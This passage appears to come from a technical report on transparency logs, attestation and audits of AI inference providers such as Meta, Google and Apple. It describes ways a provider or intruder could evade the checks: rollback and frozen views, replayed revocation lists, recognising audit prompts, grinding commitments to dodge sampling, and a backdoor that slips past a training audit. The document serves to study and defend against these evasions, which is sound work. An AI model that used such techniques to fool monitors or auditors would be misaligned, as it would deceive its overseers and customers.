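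| Type not stated | Model runtime cache, thresholds for integrity checks, integrity database, list of trending topics | Not stated |

Meta says the private artifacts include no code, but the four namespaces in the last row could still affect what users see. The white paper does not make clear whether researchers may inspect them. The processor certificates resemble Apple's hardware ledger because they identify the individual machines that Meta has authorised.

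A release goes through these steps:

1. Meta archives the artifact for researchers.
2. It submits the artifact's digest to Cloudflare.
3. Cloudflare adds the digest to the log and returns a signature.
4. Meta stores the digest with the artifact.
5. Meta releases the artifact to eligible researchers, if it is auditable and no agreement with a supplier forbids this.

The last step can take months. Suppliers sometimes tell Meta about a security flaw in confidence before announcing it, and Meta then withholds the artifact that contains the fix. Meta says these confidentiality agreements typically last up to 90 days but can run longer. Because Meta replaces the base system image every week, it would release twelve newer images before researchers saw one withheld for 90 days, and the withheld image would probably have expired.

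Before sending any messages, the WhatsApp app checks the attestation report and the listed artifacts. The report must carry a signature that leads back to AMD's root key, which Meta builds into the app. It must contain a random number that the phone has just sent, which rules out a recorded answer. It must also contain the digest of the server's encryption key, so that only the attested server can read the messages. Each listed artifact must have a valid signature from Cloudflare, whose public key is also in the app, and must not be expired or on the revocation list.

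The signature must also belong to the right namespace. Otherwise Meta could pass off a properly logged program of one kind, such as a predictor container, as the orchestrator. The phone connects only to the orchestrator, which makes similar checks on the servers that run the models.

Although models and prompts are private, anyone can see when Meta submits a new one by asking Cloudflare for the latest epochs (numbered entries) and their submission times. If the public agency from the first section had tested Meta's system on Friday, it could look for new models or prompts submitted over the weekend. Finding none would rule out a new model, but Meta could still have gone back to an older one that had not expired. If the agency found a new prompt, it could not tell what Meta had changed. Meta's account of the release process doesn't mention salts, so if outsiders can also read the digests,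 they might be able to guess a short prompt or a numerical threshold.

### A signed list instead of a Merkle tree

A footnote in the white paper says that Cloudflare's log is not a Merkle tree but "a simple log maintained by a third party", so it has no root that commits to all the entries, and Cloudflare cannot provide inclusion or consistency proofs. Meta's "transparency proof" is Cloudflare's signature on the digest, and the phone relies on that signature as evidence that the digest is in the log. A browser relies on a certificate log's signed promise in a similar way, but that promise can later be checked with an inclusion proof. With Cloudflare's log, an auditor can only look for the entry in the list that Cloudflare provides.

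| Misconduct | Merkle tree with witnesses | Cloudflare's signed list |
|---|---|---|
| Meta runs software that it never submitted | The phone finds no valid inclusion proof | The phone finds no valid signature |
| The operator signs for an entry but leaves it out of the log | The phone finds no valid inclusion proof | The phone accepts the software, and an auditor finds out only by comparing the phone's copy of the signature with the list |
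| The operator deletes or changes an old entry | No consistency proof exists between the old and new checkpoints | Someone who saved the old list can notice |
| The operator shows different lists to different people | Witnesses refuse to sign one of them | Two people can notice by comparing their lists |

The epoch numbers help a little because they are consecutive, so a deletion would leave a gap. But an operator could hide an entry by replacing it with another. If the signature covered the epoch number, two signatures for different artifacts with the same number would prove misconduct. The white paper mentions only a timestamp and a signature over the digest.

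Because Meta uses an outside operator, it cannot rewrite the log or show phones a second one by itself. But the threshold is one out of one, with Cloudflare as the only party, like the appointed auditor in the previous section. Cloudflare could strengthen the protection by putting the same entries in a Merkle tree and having other organisations countersign the checkpoints, and Meta would not have to log anything new.

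### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on sensitive data. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, one of the first features to use it was Magic Cue, which makes suggestions on Pixel 10 phones. The service runs partly on AMD processors and partly on TPUs, the AI chips Google designs.

Google's technical brief for the launch, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), says that Google publishes digests of the servers' application binaries in a ledger before those binaries handle any traffic. Google also promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence that phones and servers exchange, to commission more audits, to make more of the code available for inspection and to pay researchers who find flaws.

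At launch, the ledger was of limited use to outsiders. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report on a 100-person-day review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. They describe the ledger as internal and found that only Google, and auditors it had admitted to its systems, could check whether someone had compromised a component. They also noted that the ledger might not cover some configuration files.

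The phone also relied on Google's internal checks. The client software contained a public key, and Google's key service held the matching private key. The service decrypted a phone's data only for servers that held a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages Google's servers. Borg Prime checked a server's attestation before issuing the token. If Google as a whole decided to issue a false token, the phone would not detect it. Anderson and colleagues regard some such power as unavoidable for a company that designs its own AI chips. They conclude that the system protects users well against malicious insiders, but not against Google acting as an organisation.

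The review also found weaknesses in the procedure for checking the log:

- Google's instructions did not explain how to validate the keys that sign its endorsements of software, so the check would pass with an attacker's key.
- In the example data, the software did not verify that endorsements were in Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Auditors apparently had to check this by hand.
- A command-line tool printed whatever input it received, so an attacker could make it display a false confirmation. Google says it has fixed this.
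- The recipe for identifying a set of keys joined three fields with spaces before hashing them, so different fields could give the same hash if they contained spaces. The reviewers thought the impact minimal.

Some of these faults are small, but the missing Rekor check matters for split views. Rekor uses a Merkle tree, so requiring a Rekor inclusion proof would have made an endorsement harder to hide.

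In September 2026 Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced an update that lets Private AI Compute remember information across a user's devices. According to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), Google has released the findings of an outside audit, a revised technical brief and a tamper-proof list, open to the public, of the software on its servers. These partly fulfil the launch promises. Help Net Security writes that devices "will be able to" verify the software before sending personal data, so it is unclear whether they do so yet.

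The new memory makes that check more important. The service previously erased everything when a task ended, so a bad release could expose only the requests it handled. Google now plans to keep users' information in encrypted storage, with the keys on users' devices. The server will decrypt it while handling a request, so a bad release could also expose earlier conversations.

### Hiding users from the log operator

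Account keys let a dishonest provider choose which users see a second log, and these three systems try to prevent this. WhatsApp uses anonymous credentials and sends the request for a server through a relay run by the network company Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta. Google uses similar tokens and relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly. Apple's guide also describes anonymous routing.

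A provider that cannot recognise its target has to show the second log to many users, which makes gossip much more likely to expose that log. The protection is incomplete. For some features, the phone connects directly to the chosen server after the first step, so Meta may see the phone's address. In those cases, Meta relies on choosing randomly among a minimum number of servers and strictly limiting retries. Anderson and colleagues warn that Google might identify a user by matching the time of an initial check with the time of a request, especially when few people are using the service. Google and a relay company could also identify users by working together.

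All the checks on the phone run in software that the same company supplies, and an update could remove them. Google's separate log for its Android apps addresses part of this problem. Users can extract an app from their phone, hash it and check an inclusion proof against a published checkpoint. Google plans to have a public witness network countersign these checkpoints.

### Comparable systems at other companies

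Other AI providers are starting to offer confidential computing, partly because customers worry about their data. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian company Cohere says it cannot access business customers' data in its Model Vault service. Cohere plans to release the full serving software as open source so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak data. Kerner connects the demand for such services with recent public disputes over what customer data OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems saw and retained.

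*Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) presents TikTok's Private Verifiable Compute as a way for users to send sensitive data to a private environment that they can verify.

### The logs compared

| | Operator | Contents | Timing | Protection against split views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, software log | Apple | Digests of all code on the servers | Entry before devices send data; software within 90 days | Researchers can check consistency; anonymous routing makes targeting harder |
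| Apple, hardware ledger | Apple | Google Cloud hardware in the fleet | No time limit in the announcement | Append-only; the announcement names no witnesses |
| Meta | Cloudflare | Digests of programs, models, prompts, revocation lists and processor certificates, among others | Signature before phones accept an artifact; auditable artifacts at release, or after any supplier's embargo | Cloudflare's signature and anonymous routing, but no consistency proofs |
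| Google | Google | Digests of the servers' application binaries | Entry before the software handles traffic | Endorsements in Rekor, if someone checks them; relays make targeting harder |

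## Expired and revoked entries: how long an old version stays acceptable

A transparency log never removes an entry, so the inclusion proof for an old release stays valid. Suppose a provider logs release 41 of its server software in October. In November it finds that a crafted request makes release 41 leak other users' conversations, so it fixes the fault and logs release 42. In December an intruder takes over one of the provider's machines, installs release 41 and sends customers its inclusion proof. The proof leads to the root in the current checkpoint, which is the same one everyone else holds. Gossip and witnesses detect no conflict because there is only one log. Release 41 also satisfies the log-before-use rule, since it was logged two months earlier.

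This attack is called a rollback. A provider can also do this deliberately, for example by returning to a cheaper model that it logged and retired last spring. In a related attack, the frozen view, the attacker gives the client a genuine checkpoint from before release 42, so the client does not learn that release 42 exists.

An inclusion proof cannot help with either attack, because it shows only that an entry is in the log, not what came after it. A monitor that reads every entry can identify the newest release, but a phone does not read the whole log, so clients need extra rules.

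| Rule | What the client refuses | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum age for entries | A release that the log accepted too long ago | A flawed release that is still young |
| Maximum age for checkpoints | A checkpoint with an old timestamp | An old release with a current checkpoint |
| Revocation list | Any release on the list | Flaws that nobody has noticed or listed, and an old copy of the list |
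| Record of the newest checkpoint seen | A log smaller than one it has already accepted | An old release with a current checkpoint, and anything on first contact |
| Minimum version | A release below a set number | Flawed releases above that number |

The first three rules also need a clock that the attacker cannot set.

A minimum version can block rollbacks, but someone has to keep raising the number. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, recommends building the number into each client and raising it with every client update. However, WhatsApp updates can take up to three months to reach users' devices, according to *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), NCC Group's review of the same service.

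A maximum age for checkpoints works only if the attacker cannot put a new date on an old one. The operator can do this by signing the old root again with today's date, as certificate logs do when they have no new entries, but an intruder without the operator's signing key cannot. Witnesses prevent the operator from doing this, because an honest witness that has signed a larger tree will not later sign a smaller one. If clients require signatures from 7 of 10 witnesses, and 7 have signed the checkpoint that includes release 42, only 3 can honestly put a new date on an earlier checkpoint, so the operator would need 4 dishonest witnesses. Clients should therefore measure age from the witnesses' timestamps instead of the operator's.

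### Choosing the maximum age

If the maximum age is shorter than the publication interval, clients will reject an honest checkpoint before the next one exists. They also have to keep working when a checkpoint is late. Write A for the maximum age and D for the longest outage that clients should tolerate, with P for the publication interval and C for the countersigning delay as before:

```
A  ≥  P + C + D
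```

A is also the longest time that an attacker can keep a client on a frozen view, because an attacker who saves a checkpoint when it is signed can show it for A hours before the client refuses it. Each extra hour of tolerance for outages therefore gives the attacker an extra hour too. The table assumes a countersigning delay of one minute.

| Publication interval | Outage tolerated | Smallest maximum age, and longest frozen view |
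|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 48 h 1 min |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 25 h 1 min |
| 1 minute | 24 hours | 24 h 2 min |
| 1 minute | 1 hour | 1 h 2 min |

If clients must keep working through a day-long outage, publishing every minute instead of every day halves the longest frozen view. Nearly all of the remaining time comes from the outage tolerance. For a monitor on a frozen view, A replaces P + C in the concealment window. With one-minute checkpoints, a day's outage tolerance, hourly polling and a 24-hour response, the window is 49 hours 2 minutes, one minute longer than with daily checkpoints and no interference.

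Monitors can avoid most of this by using a shorter limit than clients. When a client refuses a checkpoint, the customer's service stops, but a monitor's false alarm takes up only a few minutes of somebody's time. On a one-minute schedule, a monitor could raise an alarm after ten minutes of silence while clients keep accepting the last checkpoint for a day.

Hess and colleagues suggest that Meta consider limiting each proof's validity to 24 hours and republishing every artifact every 24 hours. Taken literally, this sets A equal to P and leaves no room for a late publication. Republishing every 12 hours under the same limit would allow a publication to be nearly 12 hours late.

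### Meta's revocation list

Meta keeps one revocation list for everything it loads onto the WhatsApp servers. According to Meta's white paper, it publishes the list every 3 hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list expires after 24 hours. The system can therefore keep working if Cloudflare stops signing lists for 21 hours. After a longer outage, phones would not connect, because a valid list is one of the conditions for accepting any artifact.

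The server sends the list to the phone along with its attestation report. An attacker who controls the server's host machine cannot leave the list out or alter it, but can send an old copy. The protected virtual machine receives its lists from the host through a channel that stays open while it runs, so the host can simply stop passing on new ones. Suppose a system image turns out to have a serious flaw:

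| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Cloudflare signs a list that does not name the image |
| Monday 09:01 | Meta decides to revoke the image |
| Monday 12:00 | The next list names the image, and phones refuse it on honest servers |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The old list expires, and phones refuse the image everywhere |

The revoked image stays acceptable for 2 hours 59 minutes if the servers are honest, and for 23 hours 59 minutes if an attacker replays the old list. If Meta had decided to revoke the image at 11:59, the figures would be 1 minute and 21 hours 1 minute. A replay therefore keeps the image acceptable for 21 to 24 hours, depending on when Meta makes the decision. Meta does not state these limits. They follow from its two published numbers, assuming that honest servers pick up each new list at once.

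Elsewhere, the white paper describes the servers' lists as "refreshed daily". If servers fetched a list only once a day, a list that was already two hours old when fetched would expire two hours before its replacement arrived. The three-hour figure therefore seems more likely, but if the daily figure is right, the honest delay could be closer to a day.

A revocation list helps only with flaws that somebody has found and listed. It protects users from intruders and rogue employees, but because Meta writes the list itself, it does not protect them if Meta prefers to keep an old version in service.

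### Expiry over weeks and months

Versions that nobody revokes eventually expire. Meta sets the expiry period for each type of artifact by how often it releases that type, and counts from the date of Cloudflare's signature. System images are released weekly and expire after a few weeks (three, according to Hess and colleagues). Models have no regular release schedule and expire after some months.

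With weekly releases and a three-week limit, about three system images of each type are acceptable at any time. With a 90-day limit there would be about thirteen, and with no limit every image ever logged would be acceptable. An outside reviewer who wants to vouch for the service has to examine every acceptable image, since any of them could be running.

The long limit for models gives Meta months to return to a replaced model without making a new log entry. Once an old version has expired, a provider can still submit it again for a fresh signature, but monitors can then see the new entry.

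Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that issuing a new revocation list has the same security effect as re-signing every earlier artifact not on the list. A provider can therefore keep long expiry periods and still withdraw a version quickly if its revocation lists are short-lived.

### Whose clock decides

A phone checks expiry against its own clock. If that clock is two days slow, the phone will accept a one-day revocation list for up to three days. If the clock is more than a day fast, the phone will refuse every list.

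Checking expiry is harder for the servers, because they check each other's artifacts and a virtual machine normally reads a clock that its host controls. A dishonest host could set the date back by a month to make an expired image look current. At the suggestion of Bakos Lang and colleagues, Meta has the phone send its own time with each request, and the server uses whichever time is later. If the host sets the clock to 1 November and the phone sends 30 November, the server checks expiry against 30 November. Setting either clock forward can only make more artifacts expire, which may interrupt the service but cannot make an expired image acceptable. Trusting the phone adds little risk, since the messages that need protection come from it.

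Meta has since added a second safeguard. When a virtual machine starts, it gets the time from an authenticated internet time service, then keeps time using a processor counter that the host cannot influence.

### What the two audits found

Both audits took place in the first half of 2025, before Meta launched the service. Six Trail of Bits consultants spent a total of 12 engineer-weeks on theirs and reported 28 findings. NCC Group spent 115 person-days and reported 21. The firms found several of the same faults but often disagreed about how serious they were.

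| Fault | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Old artifacts never expired | Informational; resolved | Medium; fixed |
| Clients ignored the namespace | High; resolved, with a reservation | Low; fixed |
| A failed check did not stop the server from starting | Low; resolved | Not among the findings |
| Phones accepted a server that sent no proof | Not among the findings | Low; fixed |
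| Clients did not confirm the firmware version | High; resolved | Low; fixed |

Cloudflare's signatures carried a timestamp, but no client checked it, so an attacker could have run any old image with a known flaw until Meta updated the app. NCC Group rated the impact high and the ease of attack low, for a medium risk overall. When it retested on 10 April 2025, clients enforced a 90-day limit on every type of artifact, including revocation lists. The firm marked the fault as fixed because the attack no longer worked indefinitely. But a replayed list could still have kept a revoked image acceptable for almost 90 days, about as long as a slow app update takes. The three-week limit for images and the 24-hour limit for lists are much tighter.

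Clients accepted a signature from any namespace in Meta's log. NCC Group considered an attacker who redirects a phone to a genuine Meta server of the wrong type. If Meta later built a server that expected only public data, that server might write the user's private messages to its logs. Trail of Bits described a worse scenario, in which a Meta engineer could enter a malicious image in a test log that nobody monitored and few controls protected, and phones would accept it. The difference may explain why the ratings are so far apart. Meta gave clients a set of trusted namespaces and made them reject all others. Hess and colleagues still wanted each request to specify the exact type of server. Phones now trust only the orchestrator's namespace, which appears to settle the issue for them.

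Trail of Bits altered a model or prompt file so that it no longer matched its logged digest. The program that checks these files correctly failed with an error, but the main service started anyway, and users had no way to notice. Meta's engineers had written a line to make the service depend on the check, but the tool that builds the system image ignored it. Meta repaired the dependency, and a test confirmed that the service no longer starts after a failed check.

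NCC Group found a similar fault in the client's code. The client verified a proof if the server sent one, but otherwise skipped the check and reported success, so an attacker would not have needed even an old entry. The code already contained a comment that the exception had to be removed, and Meta removed it. Tests with valid files and valid proofs would have passed despite either fault, so Hess and colleagues recommend adding tests that supply a bad artifact and check that the system rejects it.

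**Firmware.** An attacker can also roll back the software inside the processor. Each AMD chip signs its attestation reports with a key that depends on its firmware version, and AMD issues a certificate that ties the key to that version. The client checked that the version in the report was recent enough but did not compare it with the version in the certificate. If an old firmware version had a flaw that let an attacker sign anything, the attacker could have forged a report that gave a newer version number. Clients now require the two to match exactly. (Trail of Bits also found that reports lacked a value unique to each session, a fault that the next section covers.)

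AMD's certificates last seven years, and AMD cannot revoke a single chip's certificate. But Meta now logs these certificates, and its revocation list covers all logged artifacts, so it can withdraw a compromised chip the same way it withdraws a flawed image.

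## Checking that the running system matches the log

Witnesses, expiry rules and frequent checkpoints cannot reveal a system that the provider never logs. For example, the provider might answer a third of its requests with an unlogged compressed copy of the logged model, or run a second, unlogged set of servers for some customers or its own staff.

Outsiders can narrow this gap by obtaining a hardware report of what the server has loaded, testing the answers, recomputing a sample of the provider's work, or demanding a cryptographic proof. These methods work only on systems that outsiders know about.

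### From measured software to the client's decision

Attestation connects a running server to a log entry in these steps:

1. The provider logs the digest of a server image, which contains the operating system and programs.
2. When the server starts, its processor hashes the image it loads. The result is the measurement.
3. A client connects and sends a random number.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the digest of the server's encryption key.
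5. The client checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker's key and that the random number is its own.
6. The client checks that the measurement is in the log.
7. If all this succeeds, the client encrypts its request with the server's key. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The weights are usually outside the image, so the measured software hashes the weight files and compares the result with a logged digest before using them.

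Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes faults in Meta's system that an attacker could have exploited while both the log entry and the measurement remained correct. The server loaded a configuration file after the processor took the measurement. An insider at Meta could have added one line to that file to make the system load an extra program at startup. That program could have copied every message to another server. Meta now accepts only harmless characters in these settings and rejects dangerous settings by name.

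The host machine also supplied tables describing the available hardware, which the measurement did not cover. A malicious host could have listed a fake device with permission to read the protected memory. Meta wrote a new startup program that verifies the tables' signatures. As a general rule, Trail of Bits recommends measuring each component the server loads or treating it as hostile.

Attestation reports originally contained no random number from the client. An attacker who broke into a server once could have saved its report and keys, then set up a fake server anywhere and shown that report to every phone that connected. Phones now prevent this by requiring their own random number in each report.

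Outsiders also can't learn what the software does from a measurement alone. If the provider publishes its source code, they can read it, but they also need to know that the logged image was built from it. With a reproducible build, they can check this by compiling the same source with the same tools, which produces an identical file. Without one, a single embedded date changes the digest, and an outsider who gets a different result can't tell a harmless difference from a hidden program. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress toward reproducible builds but that full reproducibility remained difficult. Researchers can still examine the compiled image, but this is slower than reading source code.

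Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly fixed four. It deliberately left the other eight, which were of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons. Some limits will remain however carefully a provider builds its system. The provider owns the machines, and AMD's protections do not fully cover advanced physical attacks. Customers also have to trust the chip maker. The system runs slower too, by about 20% on NVIDIA's H100 chip according to *IMMACULATE*. And a server can attest only to itself, so its report shows nothing about other machines.

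### Testing for a swapped model from outside

Most AI services offer no attestation, so customers can judge them only by their answers. If the weights of the advertised model are public, an auditor can run the model and judge whether it would plausibly have written those answers. In the *API-TAIL* test, the auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and measures each answer's surprisal, which is higher the less likely the advertised model was to write that answer. Honest providers use different temperatures (settings for how random the answers are), so the auditor first finds the temperature that best fits all the answers together. The auditor then counts the answers whose surprisal is still more than three standard deviations above the expected value. The provider fails if there are more than a set number of these, between five and eight in the settings tested.

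The table shows how often the test caught a provider that advertised the open model Qwen3.8-27B but answered 10% of requests with something else.

| Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model in the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
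| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The highest false-alarm rate among the study's 26 ordinary honest endpoints was 6.9%. An audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes on one graphics chip, so an auditor can repeat it, but each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Six independent audits with short answers would catch the third substitute in the table 91% of the time. They would also wrongly flag the honest Qwen endpoint with the highest false-alarm rate, 3.5% per audit, 19% of the time.

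Compression is much harder to detect. Endpoints that served 4-bit weights passed almost every audit that used short answers. This is partly deliberate, because the honest settings used to calibrate the test include 4-bit versions. A customer who pays for full precision would need a different test, or a log entry that gives the digest of the served weights and some way to check that digest.

A log can improve the accuracy of audits that compare a provider's model with a reference model. One provider that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of the audits with short answers and 99% of those with longer ones. If the provider had logged the full prompt, the auditor could have used it when running the reference model.

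Outsiders cannot run a closed model themselves, so they can only check whether it has changed. Chauvin and colleagues do this using only the text of the model's answers. They look for prompts where two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the answer. At the lowest temperature, the model picks either word about equally often, and a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then send each prompt three more times for each check.

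Three answers to one prompt are too few to show that a model has changed. If two words are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same word all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, which wrongly suggests that one word has become more likely. Averaging over five prompts reduces this error. In tests on open models, the method scored 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. It scored 0.87 for changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. On live services, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the shift lasted at least four days, so this rule would miss a model swap that lasted an afternoon.

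The public agency could use this method with the log. It would record its baseline when a release enters the log and repeat the test every day. If the answers shifted and no new entry explained why, the agency would have reason to question the provider. It would not have proof, because new hardware can cause the same shift.

A dishonest provider can also try to recognise the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists two countermeasures: answering benchmark questions with the real model, and mixing the real model's answers with the substitute's. Short, odd prompts that arrive every hour are easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues, whose earlier method sends the single letter "x", acknowledge that a provider could treat such prompts specially, though they expect this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore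 requires audit prompts that look like ordinary traffic. *API-TAIL* also uses natural prompts, but 200 requests from a known regulator's account would still stand out.

### Recomputing a random sample

An auditor with more access can rerun a random sample of the provider's past work and compare the results. *DiFR* (2025) describes how an auditor that has the weights and the random seed behind a model's answer can regenerate the answer and check for differences beyond normal rounding. For a closed model, the auditor would need confidential access to the weights. Otherwise the provider has to prove the result itself, as in *IMMACULATE*.

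The sample can be small compared with the provider's traffic. *IMMACULATE* gives the example of a provider that cheats on 10% of requests, and a check that exposes only one in a hundred of the cheated answers but never accuses an honest provider. Each audited request then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, so for a 95% chance overall the auditor needs

```
N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.10 × 0.01)  ≈  3,000 requests
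```

The number of requests the auditor needs depends on how often the provider cheats, but not on the number of customers. If the provider cheats on 1% of requests, the auditor needs about 30,000.

The provider has to commit to its records before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it could serve a cheaper model to everyone, wait to learn which requests the auditor has chosen, then run the logged model on those and hand over the new records. If it commits when it answers each request, for example with a hash of the model's raw output scores, it can't later change the records undetected.

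Even a prior commitment fails if the provider can work out the sample from it. Many proof systems save a round of communication by hashing the commitment and using the result to choose the sample. A dishonest provider can then make a false commitment, see which parts the hash selects, and keep changing the commitment slightly until the selection misses the false part. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured this attack on GPT-2, a small older model. They divide the computation into 27 chunks and always check the first and last. Falsifying one intermediate result spoils two of the other 25. If the auditor checked 20 of those 25, a random sample would miss both bad chunks about once in 30 draws. Each new attempt takes about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, so the provider would need less than half a second to find a selection that misses both.

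The remedy is to choose the sample with a random value that nobody can know until the commitment is final. A transparency log can establish that order. For example, witnesses might countersign a checkpoint containing the commitment at 10:01, and a public randomness service might then publish the number that determines the sample at 10:02. With daily checkpoints, the draw would have to wait up to a day, because the provider could still replace the commitment until the next checkpoint is published. Lim and Yong add that the provider must commit only once per request. If it could log ten commitments and choose one after the draw, it would again be able to guess at the sample. The auditor also has to treat a refusal to answer as a failure, or the provider will refuse whenever answering would expose it.

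*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same order to training. A customer hires an outside company to fine-tune a model and publishes the starting weights, data, random seeds and training schedule. The company saves the model's state at regular intervals during training and posts the Merkle root of the saved states on a blockchain. A random value published afterwards selects some of the intervals. A committee reruns each selected interval from its saved starting state and compares the result with the saved end state.

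The two results will never match exactly, because different chips round and add numbers in different orders. Su and colleagues therefore rerun honest training on ten types of graphics chip beforehand and measure how much the gradients (the corrections that training computes at each step) normally differ. The committee rejects any difference more than three times the normal size. When the limits came from another dataset, the committee rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals. At that rate, an honest company with 25 intervals to check would fail about a quarter of the time, so it matters that the limits come from similar work.

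In the tests, companies skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, trained at lower precision or altered the data. The committee's check caught every case, but the reported 0% success rate for attackers covers only the intervals that the committee reruns. In the recommended setting, the committee reruns 25 of the 500 intervals in a million-step run, which adds 14.3% to the job's total computation. The committee has about a 93% chance of rerunning at least one tampered interval if a company tampers with 50, but a 5% chance if the company tampers with only one.

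That gap matters for backdoors. In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues changed all ten chosen predictions by tampering with 100 of 10,000 steps for each one, while ordinary accuracy scores barely moved. If such tampering fitted inside one interval and its effect lasted until the end of training, the committee would probably miss it. To cover this risk, Su and colleagues rely on a deposit, about $493 in the recommended setting, which the company loses if it fails an audit. This may deter a company that wants to save on computing, but not one that someone has paid well to plant a backdoor.

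### How far apart to save training checkpoints

Engineers also call the saved training states in this scheme checkpoints, but they are different from a log's signed checkpoints. To check the interval between two saved states, a verifier starts from the first and repeats every training step up to the second. If the states are 2,000 steps apart, the smallest possible check is 2,000 steps. Saving states more often allows smaller checks but takes more storage.

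The table uses Su and colleagues' figures for the resources used to train one 24.9-million-parameter layer of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. In each row the committee repeats 5% of a million steps. The last column is for a company that tampers with 100 consecutive steps between two multiples of 100. The storage figure in the middle row is scaled from those in the other two rows.

| Steps between saved states | Intervals rerun | Storage | Total cost against unchecked training | Chance of catching the tampering |
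|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 90.6 TiB | 16.5 times | 99.4% |
| 100 | 500 | about 0.9 TiB | 1.29 times | 5% |
| 2,000 | 25 | 46 GiB | 1.14 times | 5% |

If a state is saved at every step, the tampering spoils 100 intervals, and the committee is almost certain to pick at least one of them. With wider spacing, it spoils only one interval. All three rows repeat the same amount of training, so most of the extra work in the first row comes from loading and verifying saved states 50,000 times. The wider settings take less work, but they are good only at catching cheating that runs through much of the training.

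This kind of check can also expose a developer that trained on different data from what it committed to. If the committed data lack a book that the developer trained on, rerunning an interval that used the book will give a different result. The method detected when a company changed a single token of the text. But the committee has to see the data and the weights, and Su and colleagues leave privacy to future work. They also did not test the method on anything close to training a leading model from scratch.

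The developer chooses which training run to save and commit, so rerunning it cannot reveal another run that the developer kept secret. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for governments in which data-centre chips would occasionally record a hash of the weights they were holding. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to account for the hashes they found. An undeclared run would leave hashes that match no declared run. The scheme requires changes to the chips' built-in software and a right to inspect the chips, and a provider's transparency log cannot supply either.

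### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show anyone that a computation used the model it committed to, without revealing the weights. The provider would log the commitment once. To check an answer, a customer would need only that log entry, the request, the answer and the proof, and would not have to trust a chip maker or a committee.

Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that the most efficient earlier system takes 71 to 93 times as long per graphics chip to produce a proof as an ordinary server takes to read the prompt. Song's new design proved an answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough for a phone, in about 450 seconds of graphics-chip time. Checking an 8-megabyte proof file takes about 10 milliseconds. Song leaves open whether this faster design hides everything it should.

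Lim and Yong worked with a much larger model, Llama-2-70B, and do not claim to hide the weights. Proving five of its 163 chunks took about 21 minutes. Running the model in the whole-number arithmetic that their proof system requires took far longer, roughly 13 hours going by the shares they report, for a context of at most eight tokens. In their accuracy measurements on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time, so a valid proof would concern a model that differs noticeably from the one customers use.

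Song avoids that problem by checking the server's actual arithmetic, within limits for rounding. To limit overhead, the proof covers only a random sample of the computation. At the default setting, a provider may skip or corrupt just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proof's overhead by about 6.6. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, corrupts nearly all of the work and so fails at the default setting. However, a provider that substituted 49% of the tokens in every answer would pass at that setting.

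Proofs take so much computing time that they suit occasional audits better than everyday answers. Proving the 3,000 requests in the example from *IMMACULATE* at 450 seconds each would take 375 hours of graphics-chip time. A large provider could easily spare that, but the 450-second figure is for a model hundreds of times smaller than the ones it sells.

### What a logged hash settles in a dispute

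*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that a weights hash does not make a model trustworthy. This is part of a wider objection to relying on blockchain records of a model's training data and answers, and it applies equally to a transparency log. Even a truthful record of the training data does not show how a model will behave, because its behavior also depends on the training procedure. A record that model X gave answer Z to question Y does not prove that model X ran at all. The survey also argues that randomness in training makes it infeasible, even in principle, to check finished weights against the process that supposedly produced them.

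That last claim is too strong if the developer saved its intermediate states. Su and colleagues reran short stretches from saved states and allowed for normal differences between chips, so they did not need to reproduce a whole run exactly. The rest of the objection is right, which is why a log needs the other checks in this section.

A hash is more useful after a dispute begins than on the day the provider logs it. Suppose a public agency used a hosted model to score grant applications in March, and a rejected applicant sues in November. The court asks the provider for the model. Without a log, the provider could hand over a version it repaired in the summer, and nobody could tell. With a log, the court's expert can hash the file and compare the result with the March entry.

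| What the expert finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| The digest matches, and rerunning the model gives the disputed score | The logged model probably produced the score, and the court can examine how |
| The digest matches, but reruns give clearly different scores | The provider ran something else in March, or its log left out a setting that matters |
| The digest does not match | The provider has not handed over the model it committed to |
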